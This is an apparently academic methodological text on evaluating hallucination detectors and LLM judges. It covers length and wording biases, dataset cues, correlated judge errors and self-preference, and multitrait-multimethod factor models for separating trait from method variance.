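Studies disagree about how well length predicts hallucination. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling answers as correct. Length did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when judge models supplied them. The choice of length measure may explain part of the disagreement, because Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer was a weaker detector (AUROC 0.671) than the average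 length over samples (0.693).

Labels can have the same bias as the detector. Santilli and colleagues prove that if a detector's scores are related to the errors in the labels, its AUROC is systematically too high or too low, whatever the source of the relationship. Their main example is length. One common word-overlap measure favours short answers, so it wrongly marks some long correct answers as hallucinated, and when a detector that gives long answers higher hallucination scores flags them, those flags count as correct. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a related effect from duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers. The duplicates added no information, but with four repetitions the AUROC against word-overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one set of questions.

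To check for a length effect, we can correlate each score with length and then calculate the partial correlation between the detectors, which is the correlation that remains after removing what length predicts linearly:

(r₁₂ − r₁ₗ × r₂ₗ) / √((1 − r₁ₗ²)(1 − r₂ₗ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the detectors, and r₁ₗ and r₂ₗ are their correlations with length. If perplexity and semantic entropy correlated at 0.50 on Llama's answers, the partial correlation would be 0.27. The shared trait variance could be higher than this suggests, because the adjustment also removes any real connection between length and error, so reporting both correlations is safer than reporting only the adjusted one.

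### Wording and overlap with the source

Faithfulness detectors' scores can also depend on a summary's wording. Godbole and Jia's detectors tended to pass unsupported claims that reused the document's word pairs. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested this kind of shortcut more broadly. Although the title says "factuality", the metrics it tested are meant to measure faithfulness to a source document.

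They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier was confident and correct, and "hard" if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics did worse on hard summaries, and SummaC and the question-answering metric QuestEval already dropped sharply on the summaries in between. This suggests that the metrics use some of the same cues as the classifier. However, mislabelled summaries could explain part of the drop, because they are likely to end up in the hard group.

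A second test avoids that problem by editing the summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known unsupported content and compared the effect of human corrections with that of harmless edits, such as paraphrases and simplifications written by GPT-4. A good metric's score should change after the corrections but not after the harmless edits. QuestEval's scores barely changed after the corrections. SummaC and two specialised models, UniEval and AlignScore, were too sensitive to the harmless edits. Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval often fell when a sentence was rephrased with a negation, as when "mistakenly believed the test was on a certain day" became "did not realise the test was on a different day".

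Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised most metrics' scores at least as much as correcting the fault did. Whether this is a problem depends partly on what the score is meant to measure. In the earlier SummaC example, the summary's three sentences had an average support of 0.67. A fourth sentence copied from the source might score 0.99, which would raise the average to 0.75. That increase is correct if the score is meant to measure the share of supported sentences, but misleading if it is meant to show whether the summary contains an error.

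The effect of empty phrases is harder to defend. On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the fragment "the document discusses" alone scored over 0.2 higher than real summaries. Appending empty phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. These metrics would all score the padded summaries higher, and that agreement would come entirely from method variance.

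The padding and harmless edits had little effect on the scores from GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the study. Ramprasad and Wallace also gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements. It should have scored summaries that repeated those statements above summaries that were true but unsupported by the article. It got the order wrong in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. The judge's background knowledge therefore influenced a score that was meant to reflect only the source. In a matrix, this would make its faithfulness and factuality scores more alike, though an effect in about 3% of cases wouldn't raise their correlation much.

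Fluency is hard to separate from other features of wording, because a paraphrase usually changes both. The best check is again to edit the text. We can make a summary clumsier without changing any claim, then change one claim without changing the style, and compare how much each edit changes each detector's score. If the clumsier version changes the scores of two detectors, some of their agreement comes from fluency.

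### Cues in the dataset

A detector can score well on a benchmark by recognising which part of the benchmark an output comes from. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found this problem in RAGTruth, where a hallucination is content that the supplied source doesn't support. The dataset combines three tasks, including one in which models write a text from structured JSON data. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, including those of ReDeEP, a detector that reads the model's internal activations.

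| Task | Outputs labelled hallucinated | AUROC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 86% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three together | | 0.732 |

ReDeEP's overall AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task. This is possible because the overall AUROC also compares outputs from different tasks, and a detector can rank many of those pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to texts written from structured data. A rule that flagged all of those texts and no others, regardless of their content, had an AUROC of 0.712.

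The researchers then trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The AUROC of a simple classifier of the model's activations fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and none of the detectors exceeded 0.552. These results alone don't prove that the detectors had relied on the task, because detectors can fail on new data for many reasons. The low AUROCs within tasks are more direct evidence.

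All of these detectors use internal activations, so the result may not apply to self-consistency, entailment and judge detectors. But those detectors could respond to the task too. An NLI model trained on ordinary sentences may give low entailment scores when the source is a block of JSON, and a model's descriptions of a table may include different details each time. Suppose an entailment detector and a self-consistency detector both score outputs based on structured data one standard deviation higher than other outputs, and their scores are otherwise unrelated. If these outputs make up a third of the dataset, the two detectors' scores will correlate at 0.18.

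A rule that predicts hallucination from the task alone is a useful baseline. If the rule does nearly as well as a detector, we should analyse each task separately, as we would with outputs from different language models. We can also test the detector on a second dataset without retuning it. ReDeEP's AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.622 with settings tuned for Dolly, but 0.501 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

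### Errors that language models share

SelfCheckGPT-NLI, semantic entropy and entailment detectors often use closely related NLI models, so one misreading can affect all three. There seem to be no direct measurements of how much this raises their agreement. The closest evidence comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families on the task an NLI model performs, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

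On 1,000 MNLI items, the errors of nine models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those 51 items were contradiction labels that the human majority didn't give. SelfCheckGPT-NLI scores contradictions, so replacing its NLI model with a prompted language model might preserve this kind of mistake.

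Kohli converts the average correlation r into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of judges is 2.2. Many items were ambiguous, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt barely changed it, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

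*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) similarly analyzes judges choosing the better of two responses. The table includes its results on RewardBench, a set of such choices.

| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Entailment | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Preference | 0.21 | 3.5 |
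| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Preference | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three most capable judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but shared more of their remaining errors than the small models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger collection of models. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after accounting for models that shared a developer. When two of 71 models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

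These correlations could come from wrong reference labels rather than flaws in the judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and all three judges answer those items correctly, so their correct answers are counted as errors. If the judges' other errors are independent and each has a measured accuracy of 92%, their errors will correlate at about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation for the small models, but those models make far more errors of their own, so a few wrong labels matter less. The correlation of 0.56 for the best judges could therefore be largely due to wrong labels.

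Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably fix shared errors. In Kohli's study, the most closely related pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real reduction in correlation may not help much. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

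p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each judge accepts 25% of false claims, lowering the correlation ρ between their decisions on those claims from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 13.0% to 11.1%. Gorbett and colleagues observed this drop in ρ when they paired classifiers applied to the internal activations of models from different families instead of the same family. In their data, the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

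They also propose a way to find some shared errors without any labels. Both judges see a claim and its opposite, such as "5 is less than 9" and "5 is greater than 9". If both judges accept both claims, they have made the same error. The test misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors. It should also work for faithfulness, because a consistent source can't support both a claim and its opposite. A source may support neither, though, so rejecting both can be correct.

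Self-consistency detectors can also share errors with judges. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 models on difficult science questions. When at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In an exploratory comparison, smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A self-consistency detector run on GPT's answers and a Claude judge could therefore both accept the same false answer.

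Some of the agreement among GPT-4.1's answers also came from a preference for certain option positions. This is a method effect on answer stability, because a model that always picks option B looks stable on any question. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this effect.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge that shares a misconception with the model it grades will mark the resulting error as correct. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often especially those from the same company. It underestimated stronger models because it couldn't give them credit on questions it had answered wrongly.

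Shared training data can have a similar effect. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text generated by the judge itself, by a model in the same line of development or by a model in the same family. The bias was stronger when the two models were more closely related and when generated text made up more of the training data. Excluding the judge's own outputs may not be enough, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine of its judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

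A high score for a related model isn't proof of bias, because that model's answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this point about comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others'. There are two ways around the problem:

- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted rating of each answer from the judge's rating, so a good answer doesn't count as favouritism.
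- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the judge from the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 3 − 1, or 2 places.

The second method doesn't require trusted ratings, but it will underestimate the bias if the outside judges share it. This is plausible, given the correlations between different companies' models.

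Favouritism could raise some correlations in a detector matrix and lower others. Suppose we pool answers from GPT and Claude models, and a GPT judge scores the GPT answers too high on both faithfulness and factuality. This bias raises the correlation between the judge's two scores. It also lowers the correlation between the judge's scores and those of an NLI model that doesn't share the bias, even if both respond to the trait equally well.

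### What an essay audit suggests about judges

Detector studies rarely divide judges' scores into their sources of variance. Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay scoring did so for twelve judges, each of which scored 977 Brazilian essays three times. The same method would work for hallucination labels, though the percentage of variance from each source may be very different for faithfulness or factuality.

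| Source of variance in total scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Judge (some are stricter than others) | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay (a judge's particular reaction to an essay) | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Essay question | 3.5% |
| Judge by essay question | 1.0% |

The judge share affects comparisons of average scores, but it doesn't affect the correlation between two judges' scores because it reflects a constant difference in strictness. The judge-by-essay share lowers that correlation. From these figures, the scores of two judges who each score an essay once should correlate at about 0.72. Averaging unlimited repeats would remove the random part but raise the correlation only to 0.80.

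The large essay share includes anything that all the judges respond to, so it doesn't prove that they measure essay quality. If every judge scored long essays higher, the effect of length would be included in the essay share. Sunkavalli reports correlations of only 0.47 to 0.56 between the judges' scores and human scores. Errors in the human scores explain some of the gap, but the judges may also share biases that the human raters didn't have. A panel of hallucination judges could likewise agree closely about which outputs are risky because they all give informal writing higher risk scores.

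The audit also measured the halo effect as the correlation between a judge's scores for different competencies, after the adjustment for overall essay quality described earlier. The average correlation was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49 across the twelve judges. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same qualities, the judges showed a smaller halo effect than the people did. A separate human average of 0.148 is lower than the judges' average, but it came from different essays scored with a different guide.

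| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The human raters' halo estimates had been only 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores without the judges', so halo estimates from different studies aren't comparable. Sunkavalli also ran the matched comparison only after seeing the first result, which is one reason the question remains open.

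For hallucination judges, halo would mean that one obvious fault, such as an invented name, lowers the scores for both faithfulness and factuality. It could contribute to high correlations within a judge, like those between G-Eval's ratings of different qualities. To check for halo, we can ask a judge about both traits in one prompt and then in separate prompts. If the two scores correlate less when we ask separately, the shared prompt was probably adding method variance. If the correlation doesn't change, halo is still possible, because the same features of the text could affect both scores even in separate prompts. We would then need outputs that are clearly faithful but false, or true but unsupported, to see whether the judge can give one high score and one low one.

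## Separating trait and method variance with confirmatory factor models

Tests for length, wording or halo each check for one known source of method variance. A confirmatory factor model uses the correlations in the matrix to estimate the total effect of each method, including biases nobody has thought to test for. The model requires assumptions about how the traits and methods are related, and different assumptions can produce very different estimates.

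The models all start from one equation:

score = trait loading × trait + method loading × method + error

The trait and the method are the unobserved factors. For a judge's faithfulness score, the trait is how faithful an output is, and the method factor is the judge's tendency to score that output high or low regardless of which property we ask about. A factor's loading is its weight in the score.

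Suppose that the scores and factors all have a variance of 1, that traits are uncorrelated with methods, and that errors are uncorrelated with everything. Squared loadings are then shares of variance, so a trait loading of 0.6 means that the trait accounts for 36% of the variance in the score. To get the correlation between two scores, we multiply their equations and average over all outputs. The products of uncorrelated parts average to 0, which leaves

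t₁ × t₂ × correlation between the traits + m₁ × m₂ × correlation between the methods

where t₁ and t₂ are the trait loadings and m₁ and m₂ the method loadings. If both scores aim at the same trait, the correlation between the traits is 1 and the first term is just t₁ × t₂.

*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the same result for a whole matrix:

Σ = Λ_T Ψ_T Λ_T′ + Λ_M Ψ_M Λ_M′ + Θ

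Here Σ contains the expected variances and covariances of the scores, Λ the loadings, Ψ the correlations between factors, and Θ the error variances.

### Two explanations for a correlation of 0.35

Suppose an NLI detector's factuality scores correlate with a judge's at 0.35. We would expect this correlation if factuality accounts for 35% of the variance in each detector's scores and the method effects are independent. We would also expect it if factuality accounts for only 15%, each method accounts for 40% of the variance in its own scores, and the method effects correlate at 0.5, since 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the second case, more than half of the agreement comes from a bias that the detectors share.

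Adding a third detector of factuality doesn't solve the problem. Three detectors give three correlations, and a model with one factor and no method effects has three loadings to estimate. If the correlations are r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃, the first loading is

t₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃)

For correlations of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.35, the loadings are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. These loadings reproduce the correlations exactly, but the model could fit almost any three positive correlations equally well. It has zero degrees of freedom, meaning it estimates as many values as we observe, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the detectors share a trait.

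A one-factor model with three measures can still give an impossible answer. With correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, the first squared loading would be 1.8, so the error variance would have to be −0.8. Statisticians call this an improper solution.

Adding traits gives us more to test, but may still not let us tell the two explanations apart. The next table extends both explanations to three traits and three methods, with the same loadings for every score.

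| | Independent methods | Correlated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Variance from the method | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Variance from error | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Expected correlation between scores** | | |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.46 | 0.46 |
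| Different traits, different methods | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The two columns produce identical matrices, so we can't determine which is right from the matrix alone. A model is identified if only one set of values can reproduce the correlations, so a model that allows both columns isn't identified here. Real loadings differ from score to score, which provides more information, but if they differ only slightly, the estimates will be very unstable.

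### Four models

The most general of the four common models has a factor for every trait and every method. Traits can correlate with each other, and so can methods. The main restriction is that traits can't correlate with methods. Marsh (1989) lifted this restriction in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, using some published simulated data. The software needed over 500 iterations to recover the right values from the exact population figures, and it hadn't converged after 1,000 iterations on samples with ordinary random error. Even with the restriction, the model often fails when the matrix is small or the loadings are similar.

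Instead of using method factors, the correlated-uniquenesses model lets the uniquenesses of scores from the same method correlate. A score's uniqueness is the part that the traits don't explain. This allows a method to have several separate biases. For example, a judge's preference for short answers could affect some of its scores and its preference for formal writing could affect others. But the model assumes that different methods have unrelated biases, so it attributes any bias they share to the traits. Fitted to the matrix above, it would always return the left-hand column, even if the right-hand column were true.

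The uncorrelated-methods model has one factor per method, and these factors can't correlate. With three traits it is equivalent to the correlated-uniquenesses model, because three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations. With six traits, each method has 15 correlations between uniquenesses but only six method loadings, so the uncorrelated-methods model fits badly if a method has several separate biases. It also attributes biases shared between methods to the traits.

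Michael Eid's 2000 model has one fewer method factor than there are methods. We choose one method as the reference, and each trait factor becomes the error-free part of the reference method's score on that trait. Each of the other methods has a factor for the part of its scores that the reference method can't predict, and these factors can correlate. The model therefore assumes that we want to compare the other methods with the reference. Interpreting its trait factors as free of method effects would be misleading.

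Three traits and three methods give nine scores, which have 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 observed values. The table shows how many parameters each model estimates from these values. It uses the simplest form of Eid's model, with one factor for each method except the reference method.

| | Correlated methods | Correlated uniquenesses | Uncorrelated methods | Eid's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
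| Trait loadings | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Method loadings | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Error or uniqueness variances | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Correlations between traits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlations between methods | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlations between uniquenesses | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Degrees of freedom | 12 | 15 | 15 | 17 |

A model with positive degrees of freedom can be tested against the correlations, but it may not be able to separate traits from methods. The general model has 12 degrees of freedom and still can't distinguish between the two explanations above.

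Assuming that methods have unrelated biases is risky for hallucination detectors. In Godbole and Jia's study, for example, specialised checkers and GPT judges both did poorly on unsupported claims that reuse the source's wording. The correlated-uniquenesses model would count this kind of shared error as faithfulness.

### How often the general model fails

In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey (1991) fitted these models to 435 matrices. They built 255 from a four-wave survey of 1,556 American boys, treating each wave as a method, and simulated the other 180. They counted a solution as proper if the software converged and all the estimates were possible values.

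| Model | Proper solutions, real data | Proper solutions, simulated data | Average error in trait loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | 24% | 22% | −0.015 |
| Correlated uniquenesses | 99% | 96% | +0.020 |
| Uncorrelated methods | Not tested on all 255 | 33% | +0.035 |

The last column compares the proper solutions for the simulated data with the true values. The correlated-uniquenesses model looks clearly best, since it nearly always gave a proper solution, was almost as accurate on average as the general model, and gave estimates that varied less around the true values. But the simulated biases were fairly mild, since method loadings were at most 0.50 where methods correlated, and those correlations were all below 0.50. In the example with correlated methods, the correlated-uniquenesses model would estimate trait loadings of 0.39 as 0.59.

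The general model did better on larger matrices. It gave proper solutions for all three of the largest matrices of real data, which had seven traits, four methods and the full sample of 1,556 boys, but it usually failed with three traits and three methods. This is discouraging for detector studies, because four traits and four really different methods are hard to find, even though scoring more outputs is easy.

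Forcing the software to return possible values doesn't help much. Marsh tested a version of the model that can't produce negative error variances. In most cases, the offending variances were estimated at about 0 with very large standard errors, so the solution looked acceptable but contained almost no information about those variances.

### Method factors that contain the trait

A proper solution can also be wrong about which factors are traits. One dataset that Marsh reanalysed closely resembles a panel of judge models. Six teachers independently rated 139 student essays on six qualities, including sentence structure, organisation and ideas. In the general model, the ratings loaded much more heavily on the teacher factors than on the quality factors, which suggested that they mostly reflected the teachers' individual biases.

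Marsh then added each student's school performance in writing, which the six teachers hadn't seen. In the general model, it correlated at 0.56 to 0.68 with the method factors, which were supposed to represent each teacher's bias, and only 0.14 to 0.30 with the trait factors. A teacher's personal bias shouldn't predict how well students write at school. More plausibly, the method factors had absorbed the overall quality of the essays, and they correlated with each other because the teachers agreed about that quality.

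In the model with uncorrelated methods, school performance correlated at 0.71 to 0.89 with the trait factors and did not correlate significantly with five of the six method factors. This supports the simpler model here, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that the schools shared with the six teachers, such as overrating long essays.

Model fit doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In another dataset, 189 people answered questions in four formats about the emotional, behavioural and intellectual sides of their attitudes to the church. The general model fitted extremely well, but 7 of its 12 trait loadings weren't significant, and the number of days people attended church each year correlated more strongly with every method factor than with any trait factor. The correlated-uniquenesses model fitted slightly less well, but in that model attendance correlated most strongly with the behavioural trait,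 as the original researcher had predicted.

A sharp fall in trait loadings when we add method factors is a warning sign that we can check without an outside measure. For detectors, we could also use errors that researchers have inserted deliberately, as Fadeeva and colleagues did with retrieved passages. If the method factors predict which claims conflict with the altered passages better than the faithfulness factor does, the factors are mislabeled.

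### A dispute about what the trait factor means

Researchers still disagree about which model is best. In 2013, Castro-Schilo, Widaman and Grimm simulated data from the general model, then used several models to estimate how strongly the traits correlated with outside variables. Some estimates from the correlated-uniquenesses model and Eid's model were biased. Geiser, Koch and Eid replied in 2014 in *Data-Generating Mechanisms Versus Constructively Defined Latent Variables in Multitrait–Multimethod Analysis*.

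The disagreement is partly about definitions. Suppose that the trait accounts for 70% of the reliable variance in the reference method's scores and a bias accounts for the other 30%. Suppose also that an outside variable correlates at 0.60 with the trait and is unrelated to the bias. In Eid's model, that variable's correlation with the trait factor will be 0.60 × √0.70, or about 0.50. This is the correct correlation with the reference method's error-free score, but it is lower than the correlation with the trait itself.

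The simulation shows that the alternatives can mislead us if the general model is true, but it can't show that real scores arise the way that model describes. We rarely know this for detectors, so a trait estimate that changes considerably from one model to another isn't safe to report as a single number.

### Testing corrected correlations directly

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose a way to avoid most of these estimation problems. They use a separate factor for each combination of trait and method, instead of dividing scores into trait and method factors, and estimate the correlations between those factors. Each factor needs several scores, preferably at least three, to separate what the scores share from random error. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the error-corrected correlations, with a standard error for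 every comparison.

Their example uses 18,047 eighth-grade students from four countries. The traits were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement. Five school subjects took the place of methods. The resulting 25 factors have 300 correlations, with these averages:

| Pairs of factors | Average correlation |
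|---|---|
| Same trait, different subjects | 0.43 |
| Different traits, same subject | 0.39 |
| Different traits, different subjects | 0.15 |

The same-trait average exceeds the average for unrelated pairs by 0.28 and the same-subject average by only 0.04. Both differences are significant, with standard errors of at most 0.005. Treating the subjects as the traits changes the second difference to −0.04. As with Thorndike's intelligence tests, the same correlations support one choice of traits and count against the other, so Marsh and colleagues recommend analysing both.

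In a detector matrix, this would mean comparing scores that use the same evidence with scores that use the same engine. We could get three scores for each combination of evidence and engine by varying the prompt, the division of the source or the batch of samples, as when estimating reliability. With three kinds of evidence and three engines, this gives 27 scores per output. If the faithfulness and factuality prompts share the same change of wording, the factor model should allow the residuals of those two scores to correlate. Marsh and colleagues advise specifying such correlations in advance, not adding them later to improve the fit.

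Marsh and colleagues also use the averages to divide up the variance. About 15% is common to all of a student's scores, 28% is specific to a trait, 24% to a subject, and the remaining 33% to one trait in one subject. They argue that the four standard models can't detect this last part because the models assume that trait and method effects are additive, and that validity is therefore uniform across combinations. The claim of uniform validity is too strong, since each score has its own loadings. But with only one score per combination, those models would treat the 33% as error.

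This approach rarely has convergence problems, but it doesn't measure how much of a correlation comes from a shared bias. Three wordings of a prompt may all assign higher risk scores to long answers, and that bias then becomes part of the factor. In the example with two explanations, removing random error would raise the three correlations from 0.35, 0.46 and 0.26 to 0.64, 0.84 and 0.47, whichever explanation was true. Marsh and colleagues present their approach as a complement to the other models, and using it first makes sense.

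### Fixed detectors and sampled judges

The choice of model also depends on how we chose the methods. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) uses Eid and colleagues' distinction between interchangeable and structurally different methods. Interchangeable methods are drawn at random from a pool of equivalent ones, such as randomly chosen students who rate a professor. Structurally different methods are fixed, such as a person's own report of depression and a parent's report. Neither report can replace the other, because each may contain information that the other lacks.

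This distinction comes from research on human raters, but it seems to apply to detectors too. Self-consistency, entailment and judge detectors are structurally different because replacing one with another changes the information we have about an output. The same is true of the engines in the evidence design. Eid's model is intended for structurally different methods like these.

Judges may be interchangeable if we draw them at random from a pool for each output, but three named judges that score every output are closer to fixed methods. Marsh faced the same difficulty with six teachers. He treated them as fixed, although he thought they were more like a sample from a larger group, and in 1989 he knew of no solution.

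The model for interchangeable methods gives every judge the same loadings and the same intercept, which assumes that all judges respond equally to the trait and are equally strict. We can test this by checking whether the fit gets much worse when we impose these equalities. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3-8B would surely fail this test, because they labelled Mistral's answers so differently with the same prompt.

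The interchangeable model also assumes that the judges' biases are unrelated, which random selection doesn't guarantee. If every judge in the pool rates the same popular misconceptions as true, those shared errors become part of the factuality factor. We could then generalise from our sample to other judges in the pool, but not to whether the answers are true.

Some studies will need both structurally different methods, such as an NLI model and a self-consistency detector, and interchangeable ones, such as a random sample of judges. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* describes a model that combines both kinds and can also track scores over time.

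Using the wrong model can make a method factor collapse, meaning that its variance or most of its loadings are no longer significant. In simulations with one trait and three methods, *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* found this more often when a model with a free factor for every method was fitted to data from structurally different methods. Common fit measures often did not reveal the error. However, Eid's model generated those data, so the simulation favours that model, just as Castro-Schilo and colleagues' simulation favoured the general model.

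Dropping a collapsed factor changes what the trait means. In a 2006 study of quality of life, Chen and colleagues found that the specific factor for mental health had a negative variance and removed it. The general factor then represented mental health rather than overall quality of life. Similarly, if the judge's method factor collapsed in a detector study and we dropped it, the factuality factor would represent whatever the judge measures, and we would in effect have made the judge the reference method without deciding to.

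### Human labels as the reference method

*Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* suggests using either the most trusted method or the one that differs most from the others as the reference. In a study of gifted children, for example, researchers chose an ability test over ratings from the children, their parents and their teachers. For hallucination detectors, human labels are the obvious choice on both grounds.

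With human labels as the reference, the faithfulness factor represents the reliable part of what the annotators labelled as faithful, rather than faithfulness itself. The model predicts each detector's error-free score from this factor, and the part it can't predict counts as the detector's method effect. Human labels have no method factor, so anything the annotators consistently miss becomes part of the definition of the trait.

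Suppose actual faithfulness accounts for 70% of the reliable variance in the human labels, and the annotators' shared errors account for the other 30%. A perfect detector would correlate with the faithfulness factor at √0.70, or 0.84. In the model, 30% of the detector's variance would then count as method variance, although the detector has no bias. A detector trained on labels from the same annotators might learn their errors and appear to have less method variance than the perfect one.

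Correlations between the detectors' method factors are ambiguous for the same reason. Two detectors may both depart from the human labels because the same wording causes errors in both, or because both catch hallucinations that the annotators missed. The second explanation is plausible because RAGTruth's original annotators overlooked many hallucinations. Someone should recheck the outputs on which the detectors agree with each other but not with the annotators before we describe a shared method factor as bias.

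Each trait also needs its own human measure, because using one general "hallucination" label as the reference for all three would make the trait factors identical. Annotators can label faithfulness and factuality separately, as they did for part of Fadeeva and colleagues' dataset. For stability, they would have to read the sampled answers and decide which ones mean the same thing.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

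Standard factor models assume continuous scores, but many judges and most annotators give only a verdict. Treating verdicts as ordinary numbers lowers the correlations. If two detectors' underlying scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.60, and each detector flags the riskier half of the outputs, their verdicts correlate at only 0.41.

The ceiling that unequal flagging rates put on correlations can also look like method variance. If a judge flags 10% of outputs for every trait and an NLI model flags 50%, correlations can reach 1 within each method but only 0.33 between them. A factor model might then show strong method effects only because the judge flags fewer outputs.

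Using the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", if they are available, avoids much of this loss. Otherwise, we can assume that each verdict depends on whether an unobserved continuous score crosses a threshold. The model estimates the thresholds from the flagging rates and fits the factors to the correlations between the underlying scores. This removes the effect of strictness if the assumed distribution of the scores is roughly right, but it needs enough outputs in every combination of verdicts. If two detectors almost never both flag an output, the estimated correlation between their scores will be very uncertain.

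Another option is to average a detector's verdicts on the separate claims in an answer, which gives a nearly continuous score. *Recent developments in maximum likelihood estimation of MTMM models for categorical data* warns that such averaging discards useful information about individual items. For example, two detectors that each flag two claims out of ten would receive the same score even if they flagged different claims.

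The threshold approach is harder to justify if the trait comes in categories. Supported, contradicted and undetermined claims, for example, don't obviously lie on one scale. *Multimethod latent class analysis* describes a model that assigns outputs to unobserved categories instead of positions on a continuous factor. The model separates whether raters can tell the categories of one trait apart, such as contradicted and undetermined claims, from whether the categories of two traits go together, as they would if nearly every unfaithful claim were also false. A single correlation would mix the two. Even if two judges agreed perfectly about which claims are contradicted, their ratings couldn't show that faithfulness and factuality differ if the dataset had no true claims that the source fails to support and no false claims that it supports.

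## Designing a study that could answer the question

Since most source documents are mostly true, a study has to create the false but faithful claims that separate faithfulness from factuality.

### Two sources and two answers

Researchers could start with a fact, such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, and write two versions of a source document, one with the true year and one with a false year. They would then write two answers that differ in the same way and pair each document with each answer, which gives four outputs.

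| Year in the source | Year in the answer | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | Yes | Yes |
| 1889 | 1899 | No | No |
| 1899 | 1889 | No | Yes |
| 1899 | 1899 | Yes | No |

Faithfulness and factuality are uncorrelated across these four outputs. Each answer also appears once as faithful and once as unfaithful, so its length, style and fluency can't explain a difference between its two faithfulness scores.

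Factuality is harder to isolate, because a true answer can't be made false without changing the answer itself. Taking each false answer from the correct answers to other questions helps. The year 1899, for example, is then correct for one question and false for another, so a detector can't succeed by flagging particular names or dates.

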